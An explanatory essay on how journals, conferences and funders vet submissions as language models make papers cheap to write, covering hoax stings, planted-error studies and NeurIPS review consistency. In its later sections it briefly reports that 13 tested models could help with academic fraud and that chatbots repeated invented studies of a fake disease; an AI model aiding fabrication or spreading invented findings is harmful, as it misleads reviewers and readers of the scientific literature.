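# Vetting submissions when AI makes them cheap to write and hard to detect

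## How submissions are vetted, and what cheap generation changes

Journals, conferences, preprint servers, grant funders and prize competitions are gatekeeping institutions, meaning that they select among submissions and so decide which research gets attention, money or credit. Most use peer review, in which specialists in the same field read the work and advise on whether to accept it.

These procedures date from a time when a plausible-looking paper or proposal took weeks or months to produce. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft one in an afternoon, and AI agents built on them can run experiments and write up the results with little human help. Submissions have risen sharply over the same years. The publisher Elsevier received more than 4.2 million article submissions in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024, and Springer Nature's count rose by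 more than 30% to 3.1 million. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) compares these company figures with growth in scientific publications of roughly 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

### The route a submission takes

Arrangements vary, but the usual division of labour looks like this:

| Institution | Who screens first | Who reviews | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
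| Journal | Staff, then an editor | Usually two or more outside experts | The editor | Libraries through subscriptions, or authors through publication fees |
| Conference | Programme chairs | Committee members, many of them also authors | Area chairs and the chairs above them | Attendees, through registration fees |
| Preprint server | Staff and volunteer moderators | Nobody | Staff and moderators | Universities, foundations and donors |
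| Grant panel | The funder's staff | Outside experts and panel members | The funder, usually following the panel's ranking | The funder |
| Prize jury | The organiser's staff | The jurors | The jury | The sponsor, sometimes with entry fees |

Journal staff begin with technical checks. According to ASAPbio (2021), a non-profit that works on publishing practice in the life sciences, they check that the files are complete, that there is no suspicious overlap with existing text, and that the paper includes disclosures about funding, ethics approval and competing interests. An editor then considers whether the paper fits the journal's field and its standard of novelty. If it doesn't, the editor rejects it without consulting reviewers, which is known as desk rejection. These steps take between a day and a couple of weeks, and hardly any of this work tests whether the results are right. Reviewers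 assess that, and there are two or more of these experts according to Springer Nature's guide *How to peer review*. Under BMC's *Editorial process after submission*, they judge whether the methods, analysis and interpretation are technically sound. The editor reads their reports and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revision.

Conferences matter more than journals in computer science, and they vet papers in similar steps but to a fixed deadline. Under the 2026 handbook of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, reviewers bid for papers, read them without knowing the authors' names, and give separate scores for quality, clarity, significance and originality. An area chair then leads a discussion, drafts the decision, and goes through it with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs and reports to the programme chairs. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review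 Cycle* says that area chairs' judgement "largely determines our program". How closely anyone checks the work varies a lot. Reviewers need not look at the supplementary material, and those who choose "fairly confident", the middle of five options, also declare that they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details.

ICLR (2026), another large machine learning conference, received 19,525 submissions for its 2026 meeting. Organisers desk-rejected 779, authors withdrew 5,042, and more than 13,700 went through to a decision. The conference's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each.

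Preprint servers do much less vetting. arXiv, which has posted physics, mathematics and computer science papers since 1991, does not peer-review them. Its moderators can decline a paper that lacks originality or contains falsified content, but if they do nothing, arXiv posts it. The server's page for *Volunteer Moderators* describes a typical day as checking ten papers in about ten minutes.

Grant applications mostly describe work that nobody has done yet, so reviewers can judge the plan and the applicant's record but have no results to check. There is fairly little research on how well they do this. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* found 105 items on the effectiveness or burden of grant review, 70 of them peer-reviewed publications. Prize juries usually see finished entries and apply the sponsor's rules.

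The table leaves out reviewers' time, the largest contribution. Scholars nearly always review without pay, and graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the work, as Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* A journal short of reviewers therefore can't raise wages to attract more. The burden of reviewing also usually falls on someone other than the person who submitted the paper. NeurIPS requires at least one author of each accepted paper to register for the conference, but a rejected paper takes just as much reviewing and brings in no registration.

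### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who worry about AI-written submissions often have one of three things in mind.

- **Who wrote it?** A person, a machine, or some mixture.
- **Is it sound?** A submission is sound if the work it reports supports its claims, and unsound if not, whoever or whatever wrote it.
- **Does it matter?** A correct result can be trivial, or already known.

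Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two. Paper mills, which sell authorship of fraudulent or worthless papers, were producing unsound work by hand long before chatbots. By contrast, *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories run by people deployed 936 AI agents, which produced 936 studies complete with code and data. In blinded comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour and on how well the measurements supported the claims, while the human preprints scored higher on novelty and significance. In that comparison at least, the AI-generated studies fell short because they mattered less, and a check for correctness would have let them through.

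The questions also take different kinds of work. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a reviewer can often form a first view of novelty and significance from an abstract, a figure and a knowledge of the field. Judging soundness requires following the reasoning through evidence, methods and unstated assumptions, and every new reader has to do it again. Bichler and Gopal divide the work slightly differently. They think AI can take over more and more of the technical validation, but people who answer to a scholarly community should still be the ones to endorse a paper as significant. They explicitly do not assume that those people judge significance better than AI does.

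Authorship gets the most attention, probably because it looks like a shortcut to judging soundness. The shortcut works only if reviewers can recognise machine-written text and such text is less likely to be sound. The common assumption that machine writing is now undetectable needs to be tested against the error rates of AI-text detectors, classifiers that estimate from the wording whether a machine wrote a passage. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a paper's claims hold.

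### Two filters, one of them gone

Submissions used to be filtered by reviewers' judgement and, less visibly, by the effort of writing them. Someone with a weak idea had little reason to spend three months polishing it when it would probably be rejected. Ma calls this effort "a rough filter", an apt description because it presumably also kept out good work by people who lacked time or fluent English.

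Bergstrom and Gross (2026) model this idea mathematically in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. Suppose publication in an elite journal is worth *v* to an author, and submitting has a cost *c*, which includes the delay if the paper is rejected. The author privately judges how good the paper is, and so how likely the journal is to accept it, a probability *a*. Submitting is worthwhile only if *v* × *a* exceeds *c*, so nobody submits a paper whose chance of acceptance is below *c*/*v*. If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, the cut-off is a 20% chance. If it is worth ten times the cost, the cut-off falls to 10%, and the journal receives many more papers that are unlikely to be accepted.

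In their model the manuscript already exists, and *c* is the cost of submitting it. AI mostly reduces the earlier work of producing it. The logic still seems to apply, because authors will try papers with weaker prospects when the total burden of writing and submitting is smaller. Easy generation removes most of this first filter, though delay and reputation still deter some submissions, and the second filter has to catch what the first no longer does. Ma argues that the work of checking has fallen far less than the work of writing.

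It's less clear how much of the recent growth AI has caused. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that the fact that papers are easier to produce does not by itself prove that this caused submissions to rise, or show whether the submissions are valid. Submissions were already rising before 2022 because careers depend on publication counts.

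### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a conference receives 1,000 submissions, of which 300 are sound. Its reviewers accept 60% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones. The conference therefore publishes 180 sound papers and 70 unsound ones, so 28% of its published papers are unsound. AI then makes papers easy to write, and the number of unsound submissions triples to 2,100.

| Scenario | Sound / unsound submissions | Sound / unsound accepted | Unsound share of accepted |
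|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 / 700 | 180 / 70 | 28% |
| Unsound submissions triple | 300 / 2,100 | 180 / 210 | 54% |
| Overloaded reviewers also accept 20% of unsound ones | 300 / 2,100 | 180 / 420 | 70% |

In the second row, the reviewers are as good as before, but more than half the papers in the programme are unsound. To keep the unsound share at 28%, they would have to accept only about 3.3% of unsound papers instead of 10%, while handling 2.4 times as many submissions.

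The ratio of unsound to sound papers in the programme equals their ratio among submissions multiplied by the ratio of their acceptance rates. Initially, this is 700/300 × 10/60, or about 0.39 to 1. Tripling the number of unsound submissions triples the result, and doubling the rate at which reviewers accept unsound papers then doubles it.

In the example, acceptances grow from 250 to 600, which few venues could manage. If the conference still accepted only 250 papers, and the same share of them were sound as in the second row, it would accept about 115 sound papers, down from 180.

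It also assumes that AI doesn't help anyone do sound work, which is surely too pessimistic. If sound submissions also tripled, to 900, the unsound share would stay at 28%. But reviewers would have three times as much to read, and if that raised their error rate to 20%, the unsound share would still rise to 44%.

A rising share also affects researchers who write good papers. Bichler and Gopal measure the value of a journal's endorsement by the share of endorsed papers that are genuine contributions. If every sound paper in the example counts as genuine, acceptance loses more than half its value between the first row and the third. In their model, these researchers may stop submitting, and their participation can collapse abruptly once the journal endorses enough junk.

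### The three quantities that decide the outcome

The **base rate** is the share of all submissions that have a given property, in this case being unsound. In the example, it rises from 70% to 87.5%. Nobody observes it directly at a real venue, so people use proxies. On ScholarOne, a widely used submission system, desk rejections grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025 while submission decisions grew by 43%, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026), a guest post that treats desk rejection as a reasonable proxy for quality. Hansen's *The Pressure Point* (2026), written for the company that sells ScholarOne, reports the same trend as a rise from 1.69 to 2.49 desk rejections per acceptance. This proxy is ambiguous, because editors who are short of reviewers will also reject papers they would once have sent out for review. ICLR's submission policies for 2027 offer a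 second hint. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the programme committee, and those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of the rest. This suggests that submissions from outside the committee were weaker, though an inexperienced author can still be right.

The **false acceptance rate** is the share of unsound submissions that a gatekeeping institution accepts (10% and then 20% above). Researchers can measure it by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many get through.

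**Review capacity** is the amount of competent reviewing an institution can obtain in a given period. According to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), ScholarOne's pool of reviewers has grown by 54% since 2018 and the number of invitations has more than doubled, but the share of invitations that reviewers accept has dropped from 43% to 22%. Reviewers are therefore agreeing to roughly the same number of reviews as before. Some venues have expanded their capacity. Verma reports that the AI conference AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 for 2026, when submissions doubled to nearly 29,000.

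Expanding review capacity makes reviews less accurate, which raises the false acceptance rate. Bergstrom and Gross assume that editors invite their most accurate reviewers first. When the load grows, editors must either give those reviewers more work or recruit less accurate ones, and reviews get noisier either way. Noisier reviews give weak papers a better chance, so more authors submit them, and the load grows again.

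Overload can also lead venues to reject sound papers unread. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, reproduces a letter in which a journal declined a bioinformatics paper without review because its reviewing capacity had "not been able to keep pace". If the conference in the example rejected half of its 2,400 submissions at random without review, the unsound share would stay at 54%, but the number of sound papers it accepted would fall from 180 to 90.

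## What hoax and sting submissions showed

The worked example assumed that reviewers accept 10% of unsound papers. The best-known tests of real venues are stings, in which someone submits a deliberately flawed or fake paper to see whether it is accepted. A hoax is a sting whose author means to reveal it publicly. Most stings test whether a venue accepts bad papers, but one of the earliest tested how venues treat papers that had already passed review.

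### Published papers, submitted again

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took 12 articles that 12 well-regarded American psychology journals had published 18 to 32 months earlier. The original authors came from prestigious departments. Peters and Ceci replaced their names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it. These journals generally rejected about 80% of the submissions they received, and their reviewers could see who the authors were.

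Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article, which removed three articles from the test. The journals rejected eight of the other nine. Sixteen of the 18 reviewers recommended rejection, many citing "serious methodological flaws". Either the first reviewers had missed real flaws, or these reviewers were wrong to report them.

With the 80% rejection rate, eight or more rejections out of nine would happen about 44% of the time if an earlier acceptance had no bearing on the second decision. If published articles had an even chance of being accepted again, it would happen about 2% of the time. So the articles fared much as ordinary submissions would.

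Nine papers is a small sample, though, and the design can't show the cause. Reviewers may often disagree with each other, or they may have marked the papers down because they didn't recognize the institutions. The findings were also two years old by then, which may have counted against them. Peters and Ceci didn't send any of the articles under invented names at famous universities, a comparison that would have helped to separate these explanations.

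### Papers that nobody read

In 2005 three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that produces fake computer science papers with graphs and citations. It uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing placeholders with text. One rule might turn SENTENCE into "we confirm that THING can be made QUALITY, QUALITY, and QUALITY". Other rules list the options for THING and QUALITY, and the program picks at random until no placeholders remain. In one sentence of this form, SCIgen wrote that a type of computer "can be made stochastic, cacheable, and interposable".

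With 100 options for each slot, that single rule yields 100 million sentences. "Context-free" means that the choice for one slot doesn't depend on anything around it, so no sentence has anything to do with the next, though all are grammatical and some sound plausible.

The students sent their output to WMSCI, a conference that bombarded academics with invitations. WMSCI accepted a paper called *Rooter* without review, because none of the three assigned reviewers had sent in an opinion. The acceptance shows that the conference would take a paper nobody had read, but not that the paper would have fooled a reader. A conference in Wuhan, co-sponsored by the engineering society IEEE, did worse in 2008. It sent the fictional "Herbert Schlangemann" a review that paraphrased the nonsense paper and asked for clearer transitions, then invited Schlangemann to chair a session.

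Anyone could download SCIgen, and people soon used it for fraud. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, found at least 85 SCIgen papers in the publications of IEEE and Springer, and by early 2014 the two publishers had withdrawn 122. Most of these seem to have been fraud rather than pranks. According to Labbé, academics and students, many of them in China, had bought the papers to pad their publication records. Springer released software in 2015 that recognises SCIgen's output, but in 2021 Guillaume Cabanac and Labbé still counted 243 such papers in the literature, or about 75 per million papers in information science. Publishers had dealt with only a small fraction of them.

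The 122 retractions are better evidence than the original prank because the buyers, unlike a prankster, didn't want their papers to attract attention. Many of the papers sat unnoticed in a database for years, even though a specialist who read a page of any of them would have seen that it was gibberish.

### Journals that earn money by accepting

John Bohannon's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in *Science* in October 2013, is by far the largest of these stings. Between January and August 2013, Bohannon sent fake papers to 304 open-access journals that charged authors a publication fee. He wrote a program that generated a different version for each journal by filling in the template "molecule X from lichen species Y inhibits the growth of cancer cell Z." All the versions had fictitious authors, the same data, and the same deliberate, obvious flaws.

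By the time Bohannon stopped, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, an acceptance rate of 62% among those that reached a decision. Another 20 were still reviewing it and 29 had not answered. Only 106 journals showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, and only 36 submissions drew a comment on any of the scientific problems. Editors accepted 16 of those 36 anyway. These 16 acceptances are the clearest hint that the fee mattered, because the comments gave the editors good grounds for rejection.

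Bohannon drew his targets from two lists. The Directory of Open Access Journals is meant to include only legitimate titles. The other list was a blacklist that Jeffrey Beall, an American librarian, started in 2008 after receiving many invitations to join the boards of dubious journals, as *Predatory publishing lists* recounts. Among publishers that completed the process, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the directory. Because they all received essentially the same paper, the two groups can be compared directly, which most stings don't allow. The results also show that charging a fee doesn't determine whether a journal vets papers well. PLOS ONE charges one, but it rejected the paper and was the only journal to notice its ethical problems. Journals from Elsevier and Sage accepted it.

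Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals because, he said, they take too long to review. The sting therefore can't show that fee-charging journals are worse than subscription journals. Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the publisher PLOS, complained that it would still give readers that impression, and pointed out that Science, a subscription journal, had published a notoriously weak paper in 2010 about bacteria with arsenic in their DNA. Bohannon replied that this was shooting the messenger. Eisen seems right about the comparison, but the 157 acceptances still called for a response. In response, three journals announced that they would close, and a trade association for open-access publishers expelled two members.

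Journals that take the fee and provide little or no reviewing are usually called predatory. *Predatory journals*, an editorial by members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, cites an estimate of more than 15,000 such journals in 2021. These journals solicit manuscripts aggressively, promise very fast decisions and are vague about charges.

The best-documented recent sting to use a language model targeted a journal that behaved this way. Pascual Diago, a professor of mathematics education in Valencia, describes it in Retraction Watch's *Forget pickles and ice cream*. When the Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology invited Diago to submit a paper, Diago had ChatGPT write one about teaching mathematics through obstetric metaphors. According to its abstract, number sequences on labour charts caused "mild cravings for prime numbers". The graphs explained nothing,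 and some of the cited authors had surnames like Sneakydez and Cheatillo.

Diago submitted the paper on 3 November 2025. Nine days later the journal accepted it with minor changes and asked for citations to unrelated chemistry journals. After five minutes, Diago sent back the same file with random passages highlighted in yellow and the requested citations added, along with some invented ones. The journal gave final acceptance within an hour, then sent a bill for $2,949. It published the paper even though Diago never paid, and was still sending payment reminders in March 2026.

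Some fake journals publish AI-generated papers that nobody submitted. NBC News' *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) describes a network that published more than a hundred such papers in a few months, some under the names of real professors. One of them, Vasant Dhar of New York University, learned from a colleague about the article published under his name. *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a similar case from Gothenburg. When the computer scientist Alan Said complained about a paper published in his name, the journal kept the paper and put someone else's name on it, then changed the name again two days later. The journals presumably use famous names to attract paying authors.

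### Conclusions the editors liked

Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, wanted to know whether a leading journal of cultural studies would print nonsense if it "sounded good" and flattered the editors' political views. *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* (Sokal, 1996) describes the article he submitted, which asserted that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct and that quantum gravity has progressive political implications. It also likened the feminist idea of equality to the axiom of equality in set theory, which states that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same elements. The journal Social Text published the article in 1996, in an issue on the "Science Wars".

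The editors' explanation changes what the hoax tested. Andrew Ross, one of the editors, gave it in an email that Windward (1996) forwarded to another mailing list in *Re: Sokal article*. Social Text did not send articles to outside reviewers. The editors found Sokal's piece "a little hokey" and would have rejected it if a humanities scholar had written it. They asked him to cut some of the philosophy and footnotes, he resisted, and they shelved it. Later they decided it could run in the special issue as an example of how a physicist approaches postmodern thought. In Times Higher Education, they said they regretted publishing it.

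Sokal replied, in effect, that the editors' mistake was publishing an article on quantum physics without asking anyone who understood the subject. The two accounts mostly agree on the facts. Nobody competent checked the article, and the editors wanted it partly because a physicist had written it. If institutional prestige did sway the psychology reviewers, then judging papers by who wrote them led those reviewers to reject good papers from unknown places and Sokal's editors to accept a bad one from a credentialed ally.

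In 1996 Sokal thought his hoax showed, at the very least, that parts of the academic left were getting intellectually lazy. He later claimed only that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" had neglected their duty, and said that any wider conclusion would need other evidence. The later position is right, because the hoax tested one article in one journal. It couldn't even show that the editors accepted the article because of its flattering conclusion, since Sokal never sent equally silly work with an unwelcome conclusion.

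The "grievance studies" papers of 2017–2018 were a bigger and harder test. Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 hoax papers and submitted them to peer-reviewed journals, mainly in gender, race and sexuality studies. When journalists exposed the project, journals had published four papers and accepted three more, and seven were pending. The other six had failed, and Times Higher Education quotes the hoaxers as describing them as "retired as fatally flawed or beyond repair". Journals had therefore accepted seven of the 13 papers with a final outcome, or 54%. Depending on what happened to the seven pending papers, the final rate could have been between 35% and 70%.

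One published paper called dog parks "petri dishes for canine rape culture". The social work journal Affilia had accepted, but not yet published, a paper that contained a reworded passage from *Mein Kampf*. Unlike Sokal's article, these papers went to journals that used outside reviewers.

According to al-Gharbi (2018), the hoaxers presented the results as proof that groupthink and motivated reasoning define research on race, gender and sexuality. That claim implies that these fields differ from others, but the hoaxers submitted nothing to other fields. Medical journals aren't obviously better. In 2014 Mark Shrime, then a graduate student at Harvard, submitted computer-generated gibberish about cocoa and breakfast cereal to 37 medical journals, and 17 accepted it. But he and the hoaxers targeted different kinds of journals, so the comparison doesn't show that humanities journals vet submissions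 as well as medical journals do.

The hoaxers called their project a "reflexive ethnography", which seems fairer than "experiment" because they were learning by trial and error what these reviewers would reward. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018), who work in gender studies, place the project in a long history of political attacks on their field. They may well be right, but the hoaxers' motive doesn't change the fact that seven of the papers were accepted.

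### Data that reviewers take on trust

Some papers get through because they report facts that reviewers cannot check. In 1974 the British Medical Journal printed a report of "cello scrotum", a made-up ailment of cellists, and its author admitted the hoax only in 2009. The dog-park paper is another example, since it described field observations that nobody had made.

The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel distinguished between experiments and arguments in a letter about Sokal, printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996). A reviewer of an experiment has to take the reported methods and results on trust, they wrote, because it is generally impossible to verify them. Sokal's article made an argument, and everything needed to see that the argument was bad was on the page. By this standard, Social Text had little excuse for publishing it. The reviewers of the dog-park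 paper had some excuse because that paper reported data, though they might have asked how anyone could have collected it.

A case from September 2026 shows how this can happen without a prankster. In *The New Age of Academic Fraud* (2026), the economic historian Koyama describes handling a submission to *Explorations in Economic History* about whether the growth of textile factories had increased support for the radical left in the Ottoman elections of 1918. The question was reasonable and the paper had a strategy for separating cause from correlation. Koyama was about to send it to specialists, but then wondered whether there had been any Ottoman elections in 1918.

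One submission about the Ottoman Empire had taken its entire statistical analysis from a 2025 article about the Russian Revolution. Koyama asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to look at the paper, and it noticed that every regression controlled for distance to Petrograd. A simple plagiarism check might have missed the copying because the wording was new. Checking for references invented by a language model would not have helped much either, because most of the references were real, recent papers, though on irrelevant topics.

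The results were coherent because they came from serious research on another country. A bit of historical knowledge exposed them, but it would not have exposed results that a competent forger had invented for a real election.

### How far the numbers reach

| Sting | Accepted, of those decided | Outside review? | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Ceci | 1 of 9 | Yes | The same articles under prestigious affiliations |
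| Sokal | 1 of 1 | No | Nonsense with an unwelcome conclusion |
| SCIgen's *Rooter* | 1 of 1 | No | A conference with a better reputation |
| Bohannon | 157 of 255 | Visible at 106 journals | Subscription journals, and sound papers |
| Grievance studies | 7 of 13 | Yes | Other fields, and opposite conclusions |
| Diago, in Retraction Watch | 1 of 1 | Doubtful | Any other journal |

None of these projects also submitted matched sound papers, so none can show whether a venue favours sound work. If a journal accepted 62% of both sound and unsound papers, its review would not be selecting for soundness.

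Still, a sting on the scale of Bohannon's can be used to estimate the minimum share of published papers that are unsound. Suppose that 70% of submissions are unsound, as in the worked example, and that the journals accept 62% of those. Even if they accept every sound paper, 59% of what they publish will be unsound. The sting did not measure how often they accept sound papers, but if they accept them at least as often as unsound ones, the share will be between 59% and 70%. This assumes that the journals treat other unsound papers as they treated Bohannon's. Its flaws were meant to be obvious, so they might accept ordinary unsound papers even more often.

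For the small stings, selection is a bigger problem than the missing controls. The SCIgen students and Diago chose venues that had spammed them. People also have little reason to write up a fake paper that a journal turned down. One reader commented under Diago's post that a rejection would now be the real news. If the public mostly hears about successes, readers can learn almost nothing from a list of successful hoaxes about what share of fake papers ordinary journals accept.

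A sting also needs an unsound submission, which the author's insincerity doesn't guarantee. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg imagines a trade union's economist sending a conservative magazine arguments against the minimum wage that the economist thinks are false. Printing them wouldn't show that the magazine had poor standards, because the arguments might be good. Downes discusses a 2023 article on ChatGPT and cheating that ChatGPT itself had written. Four reviewers cleared it for an education journal, assuming that its three named authors had written it. Their mistake about who wrote it likewise doesn't show that they misjudged its quality.

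### Whether it is fair to deceive editors

The literary scholar Stanley Fish objected in The New York Times to Sokal's hoax. He argued, as quoted by Lingua Franca's correspondents, that scientists must take colleagues' reports on faith, so someone who exploits that faith damages the standards Sokal claimed to defend. Sokal had partly anticipated this objection. His article cited only real works and quoted them accurately, and editors are supposed to judge ideas regardless of who holds them.

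That defence is decent for Sokal, but it doesn't apply to hoaxes with invented data. A bad argument can do little harm once readers see through it, but a false observation can end up in someone's literature review. Futurism reports that researchers uploaded two fake studies of an invented disease, "bixonimania", to a preprint server to see whether chatbots would repeat them. Chatbots did so within weeks, and peer-reviewed papers soon cited the studies too. Diago's paper has caused less trouble. The scholarly database OpenAlex indexed it, and another article in the same issue carries its title by mistake.

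The other objection concerns the reviewers. Downes calls the ChatGPT article an experiment on its four reviewers. Portland State University took a similar view of the grievance studies papers. It found that Peter Boghossian, who taught there, had broken its rules on research with human subjects because the editors and reviewers had never agreed to take part. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, gave the three hoaxers a podcast episode to answer their critics. One critic had called the project "a hollow exercise in mean-spirited mockery".

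In the comments under Diago's post in Retraction Watch, someone writing from "an editor's perspective" threatened to send Diago's name to publishers for blacklisting. Another reader replied that no editor's time had been wasted, because the journal had no real editor. It seems the ethics of a sting should depend on whether it wastes honest people's time. A sting on a predatory journal wastes almost none but reveals little, while one on a good journal reveals more but uses hours of unpaid expert work, which is scarcer now than in 1996. A journal can avoid most of this objection by running the test itself, as some have done by planting errors in manuscripts.

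### Which failures get worse

SCIgen made nonsense papers easy to generate in 2005, and Retraction Watch's *May the sting be with you* reported in 2017 that there were too many stings for people who follow them to keep up with. Fakes that could survive a reader still took effort, and the grievance studies authors needed about a year for 20 papers. Language models have made convincing fakes easy to write too, and most people who use them this way won't reveal it afterwards. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports a test of 13 models, all of which could help with academic fraud or junk science. Versions of Claude resisted best when users kept asking.

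A more convincing fake has no advantage at venues where nobody reads submissions, since they already accepted SCIgen's output. These venues can now publish more and are harder to recognise. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* warns that poor English and crude websites no longer expose them, because generative AI can produce a polished site and convincing policies.

The profit motive is also unchanged, but AI gives journals more submissions to profit from. Writing a paper with AI takes almost no work, while the publication fee stays the same, so the fee now limits demand more than the writing does. A $2,949 bill will deter a prankster but may not deter someone whose degree or promotion depends on a publication, and a journal that relies on fees has a financial incentive to welcome more such customers.

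Editors probably still favor papers whose conclusions they like. Exploiting this used to require someone who could write convincingly in a field's style, but a model can now adapt one weak paper to the tastes of a dozen journals. A model would also let an honest tester run the control that Sokal lacked, by submitting otherwise identical papers with opposite conclusions.

Trust in reported data seems to be the failure that AI generation worsens most. It affects careful journals as much as careless ones, because a reviewer who reads every line still sees only what the authors chose to report. Inventing a consistent set of results once took statistical skill and patience, which limited the number of convincing fabrications. The Ottoman paper failed because its author copied carelessly. Reviewers who read more carefully still won't stop a better version unless they can also access the data.

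## How often reviewers catch planted errors and agree with each other

A sting ends in acceptance or rejection, so it reveals little about what the reviewers noticed. Researchers at medical journals have therefore put known errors into a manuscript, sent it to hundreds of reviewers and counted the errors each one reported. NeurIPS has tested whether committees agree by having two of them judge the same papers independently.

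### Errors planted in medical papers

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote up an invented trial of a migraine drug, with deliberate mistakes, for the reviewers of Annals of Emergency Medicine. The results didn't support the conclusions, and 68% of the reviewers missed this. Fifteen recommended acceptance, 67 revision and 117 rejection.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper the BMJ was about to publish, added eight weaknesses with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Smith, then the BMJ's editor, reported in the editorial *Peer review* (1997) that nobody found more than five weaknesses and 16% found none. If all the reviewers had had the same one-in-four chance of spotting each weakness, only about 10% would have found none, so some probably read less carefully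 than others or knew less about methods.

The largest study, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), enrolled 607 BMJ reviewers and sent them three flawed papers in turn. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing.

| Study | Reviewers | Errors planted | Average found | Effect of training or blinding |
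|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | About 3.4 major | Not tested |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 | Blinding made no significant difference |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 enrolled | 9 major, 5 minor in each paper | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major | Training added about one error at first |

One reviewer therefore reports roughly a quarter to a third of the serious errors. That can be enough to get a very bad paper rejected. In the BMJ trial, untrained reviewers found on average only about two of a paper's nine major errors, yet 76% of them recommended rejecting it. But an ordinary unsound paper may have a single fatal error, and a reviewer who misses it has no other reason to object. About a quarter of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejection even for a paper with nine major errors, so the 10% false acceptance rate in the worked example doesn't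 look pessimistic.

These studies count only the errors that reviewers wrote down. A reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper has little reason to list every other error, so the figures may understate what reviewers noticed. But that can't explain most of the misses, because the BMJ reviewers who did not reject the papers reported fewer errors than those who did.

Planted errors might also differ from natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. A missing detail is less serious than a wrong method, but the detection rate is similar to that for planted errors.

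### Training, blinding and checklists

In the BMJ trial, some reviewers attended a workshop and others received a self-teaching package. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that the two trained groups then found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 in the untrained group, but that the advantage had gone six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring or feedback, involving 616 reviewers, and found no effect on report quality, though results varied widely between trials.

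Hiding authors' names has not helped reviewers find more errors. Reviewers in Godlee's groups found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 errors, whether or not they knew who the authors were or had to sign their reports. Two other trials in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, one with 487 papers and one at five journals, found no difference in the quality of reviews. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), an earlier and smaller trial, found a modest gain in quality, from 3.1 to 3.5 on a five-point scale.

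Blinding may still make decisions fairer. In Godlee's trial, reviewers who didn't know who wrote the paper had about half the odds of recommending rejection. Knowing the names seems to have changed reviewers' verdicts but not how many faults they found, which fits the suspicion that prestige influenced how reviewers judged Peters and Ceci's resubmissions.

Giving reviewers a narrower task looks more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, a study of 120 randomised trials, trained junior researchers using a checklist tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process had. Reviewers may overlook some faults because nobody has asked them to look for those faults specifically. A reporting checklist still can't show whether the reported work happened.

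### The same papers before two committees

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, randomly chose about 10% of submissions and gave each to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the results. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, which *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes.

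| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| The same share if both had chosen at random | 74% | 77% |

If NeurIPS had repeated its review with different reviewers, about half of the accepted list would have changed. Agreement between the committees was only about a third of the way from what a lottery would produce to perfect agreement. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it is based on few accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 62% of the list would have stayed the same.

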